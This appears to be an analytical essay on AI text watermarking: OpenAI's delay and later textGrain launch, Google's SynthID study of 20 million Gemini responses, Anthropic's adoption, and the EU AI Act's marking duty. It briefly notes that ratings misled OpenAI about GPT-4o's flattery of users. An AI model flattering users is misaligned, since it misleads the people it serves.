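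OpenAI gave other reasons in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), saying it had prioritized pictures and sound. According to BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool*, the company described the text watermark as highly accurate, even after some paraphrasing, but said bad actors could easily get round it, for example by translating the text or having another AI model reword it.

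OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatize non-native English speakers' use of AI as a writing aid. This problem remains even if the detector is always accurate. Anthropic notes that its watermark is barely detectable when Claude only corrects a person's grammar, but that a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. An essay that someone writes in Portuguese and has Claude translate may therefore look as if Claude wrote the whole thing.

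### Twenty million Gemini responses

Google DeepMind (2024) announced its text watermark in May 2024, warning that it "isn't a silver bullet". Its researchers published the method in *Nature* that October. They had compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for watermarked and unwatermarked answers, using about 20 million Gemini responses, and found no statistically significant difference, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). In a separate study, people who saw both kinds of answer side by side noticed no difference in quality.

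The method also needed very little extra computing. According to Nature Asia, a second mode makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly lowers the quality of the text. The finding about quality applies to the first mode.

Thumbs-up ratings are a sensible measure here because Google wanted to know whether users would notice a drop in quality, though such ratings misled OpenAI about flattery in GPT-4o. Google's test could not measure the objection of OpenAI's users, who were concerned that other people would find out they had used ChatGPT. The test compared answers, and a watermark that doesn't make answers worse can still drive customers away once they know about it.

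### Compulsory marking in Europe

The European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a later regulation, postponed it to 2 December for systems already on the European market (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Companies that break the rule risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

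In July, about 190 organizations, including Anthropic, signed a code of practice that sets out how to comply. The code covers text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code's drafters discussed this threshold with the major AI companies.

Anthropic uses a version of Google's method. It has committed to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August, and is adding the watermark to older models. It marks text worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit the watermark to one region.

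OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. It began adding the watermark to ChatGPT's text in the EU over the following weeks but left it off by default elsewhere. Businesses in any region that build on OpenAI's models can switch it on.

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports OpenAI's test results. When set to falsely flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words changed. The older figure of 99.9% may still have been accurate for long, unedited texts.

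Suppose that ChatGPT wrote 100 of 1,000 short essays and people wrote the rest. A detector that finds 80% of the ChatGPT essays and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 human ones would be right about roughly 90% of the essays it flags. If the detection rate fell to 17% because the people who used ChatGPT had edited their essays, the detector would flag 17 of those essays and the same 9 human ones, so about a third of the flagged essays would be human-written.

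OpenAI says it limits the detector to approved researchers and expert organizations because of the risk of such errors. Anthropic promised in August to offer a detection service soon. In December, Aaronson said he was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective way to check a text (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

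### Was it the cost?

The technical limits that OpenAI described in 2024 also applied to Google, since another AI model can reword Gemini's text as easily as ChatGPT's. Google watermarked Gemini's text anyway, so these limits alone cannot explain why the two companies acted differently. A plausible explanation is that losing chatbot users would have hurt OpenAI more, because it depended heavily on ChatGPT while Google made most of its money from advertising. But Google also expected less of its watermark, which it presented as one building block among several, and comparing only two companies cannot show which difference mattered.

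OpenAI's decision in 2026 fits the cost explanation fairly well. The watermark was still easy to remove, and in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* OpenAI called text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The main change was in the law, which made it expensive to leave the watermark out and placed the same duty on OpenAI's rivals. Europeans who disliked the watermark could no longer expect to avoid it by switching to another major chatbot.

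The reaction to Claude's watermark suggests that the commercial risk was real. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reports that many people were upset about it, even though Google had apparently been doing something similar with Gemini. This would make sense if a watermark hurts a company's business most when its users hear about it. But angry posts are weak evidence of how many customers leave.

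Some objections were about quality. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that a model will sometimes choose a less precise word because the watermark favours it. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. She was defending her own rules, but Google's test supports her. *AI watermarking could make LLM guardrail adherence unpredictable* (Hale, 2026) says that watermarking may also make a model less consistent in following its safety rules, a more serious problem that Google's test would not have caught.

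Even if OpenAI held its watermark back mainly to keep customers, this would not prove that it ignored sound safety work. Suppose companies would hold back 80% of watermarks that work well, to avoid losing customers, and 95% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.84, so learning that a company held back a watermark would lower the chance that the watermark works well only slightly, from 50% to about 46%.

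Whether a watermark works also depends on its use. A watermark that can be removed with a moderate rewrite may still catch students who paste in a chatbot's answer unchanged. It would be nearly useless against a propaganda group that knew about it, especially since the group could run an openly available model with no watermark.

Better evidence could show whether fear of losing users or technical limits better explains OpenAI's delay. OpenAI could compare how ChatGPT's use changed in the EU and in similar countries where it did not switch the watermark on. A company could learn more by telling a random half of its users about the watermark and counting how many in each half leave. Outside researchers would need to measure the technical limits by running the detectors on essays and articles that people had edited in the ordinary way, including work by non-native speakers. If the detectors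 did well and many users left, fear of losing users would be the better explanation. If few users left and the detectors missed most of the edited texts, OpenAI's stated reasons would look sound.

### What a compulsory watermark reveals

When a law requires companies to adopt a technique, their adoption is very little evidence that it works. If 95% of them would comply with the AI Act whether or not watermarks worked, the likelihood ratio is 1. The 190 signatures on the code add little evidence beyond the lawmakers' decision to require marking. Google's deployment in 2024 was more informative because no law required it then, although Google had made a public promise and was adopting its own invention. Intel, by contrast, chose to verify its chips because it would have to pay for faulty ones.

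Companies can still choose how to comply, and their choices give some evidence about the methods. Anthropic picked SynthID-Text, a method published by its competitor Google, which suggests that Anthropic's engineers thought it could mark Claude's text without making it noticeably worse. The choice is weaker evidence that the method detects AI text reliably, because a company that must add a watermark has good reason to pick the one that harms its product least, even if another would be easier to detect. OpenAI said that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it had tried, including Google's, but gave no figures for the comparison.

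Businesses that can choose to turn on OpenAI's watermark may provide the best evidence of whether it is useful. Those with European customers may turn it on for legal reasons, but the Act doesn't require this of businesses that serve only other countries. If many of those turned it on and kept it on, they would probably be finding it useful.

Compulsory adoption could also make failures easier to see, because it puts watermarks into ordinary use on a larger scale than any laboratory test can. But counting those failures requires access to the detectors. While the companies control that access, a regulator can confirm that a watermark exists much more easily than it can find out how often the watermark survives a routine edit.
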